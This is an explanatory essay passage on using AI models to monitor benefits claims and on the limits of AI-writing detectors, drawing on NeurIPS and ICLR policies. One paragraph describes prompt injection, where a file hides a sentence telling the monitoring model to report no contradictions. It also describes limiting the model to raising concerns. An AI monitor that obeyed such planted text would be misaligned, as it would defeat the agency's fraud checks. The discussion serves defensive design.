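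The monitor does better when it has evidence that the claimant didn't write. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which giving auditors a research project's code and logs as well as the paper raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. Researchers can fake logs too, but this takes more work. In a benefits programme, a model could compare an application with records from employers, landlords and banks much faster than staff could, so it would help the monitor most where the agency already has good outside records.

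People still need to control the process. In a randomised study of 103 teams checking whether research results could be reproduced, the success rate was 94% for teams without AI, 91% for teams that used AI as an assistant, and about 37% for teams led by the AI.

A model that checks files is vulnerable to instructions hidden in them. An attacker could, for example, hide a sentence instructing the monitor to report that it found no contradictions. OWASP similarly notes that AI agents that guard other AI systems give attackers another target. An agency can limit the damage by letting the model raise concerns for staff to check but never letting it clear a claim or cancel another monitor's alarm.

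### When honest people use AI

An application that looks machine-written may come from someone who reads poorly, has a disability or is writing in a second language. These are the people many programmes most want to reach. A charity adviser may also send dozens of similar applications from one computer, which can look like an automated attack.

In 2026, the organisers of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used the appearance of the text to enforce a rule that people write their papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. They checked the papers with Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated text (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 of the 969 papers and required proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

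The detector seems good at recognising AI writing. It flagged fewer than half the passages in each of 159 papers published at another conference before ChatGPT existed. But the results depended heavily on passage length. The detector flagged at least 90% of the passages in 43% of the position papers when passages were 250 to 350 words long, but in only 13% of the papers when passages were about 100 words long. The organisers used the shorter passages to reduce false accusations.

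They also admitted that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the rules. They decided to put the burden of proof on authors, who would have to produce earlier drafts showing their own work. A conference can perhaps ask this of professional researchers, but people applying for benefits may have dictated their application to a phone and kept no drafts. A benefits agency that asked them for drafts would be repeating Robodebt's demand for payslips from years before.

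Even a perfect detector of AI writing would provide little evidence of fraud. Suppose 90% of cheats and 60% of honest claimants use AI. A positive result then multiplies the odds of manipulation by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises a 0.5% probability to only 0.75%. If 90% of honest claimants also used AI, the result wouldn't change the probability. Detectors can also be unfair. Studies cited by Wang and colleagues raise particular concerns about false alarms on people who aren't native English speakers.

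ICLR's 2026 policy is a better starting point for benefit programmes. ICLR let authors use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for false claims and invented data whether or not a model had written the text. A benefits agency could even drop the disclosure rule, because using a chatbot to write a letter doesn't affect whether the payslip sent with it is genuine.
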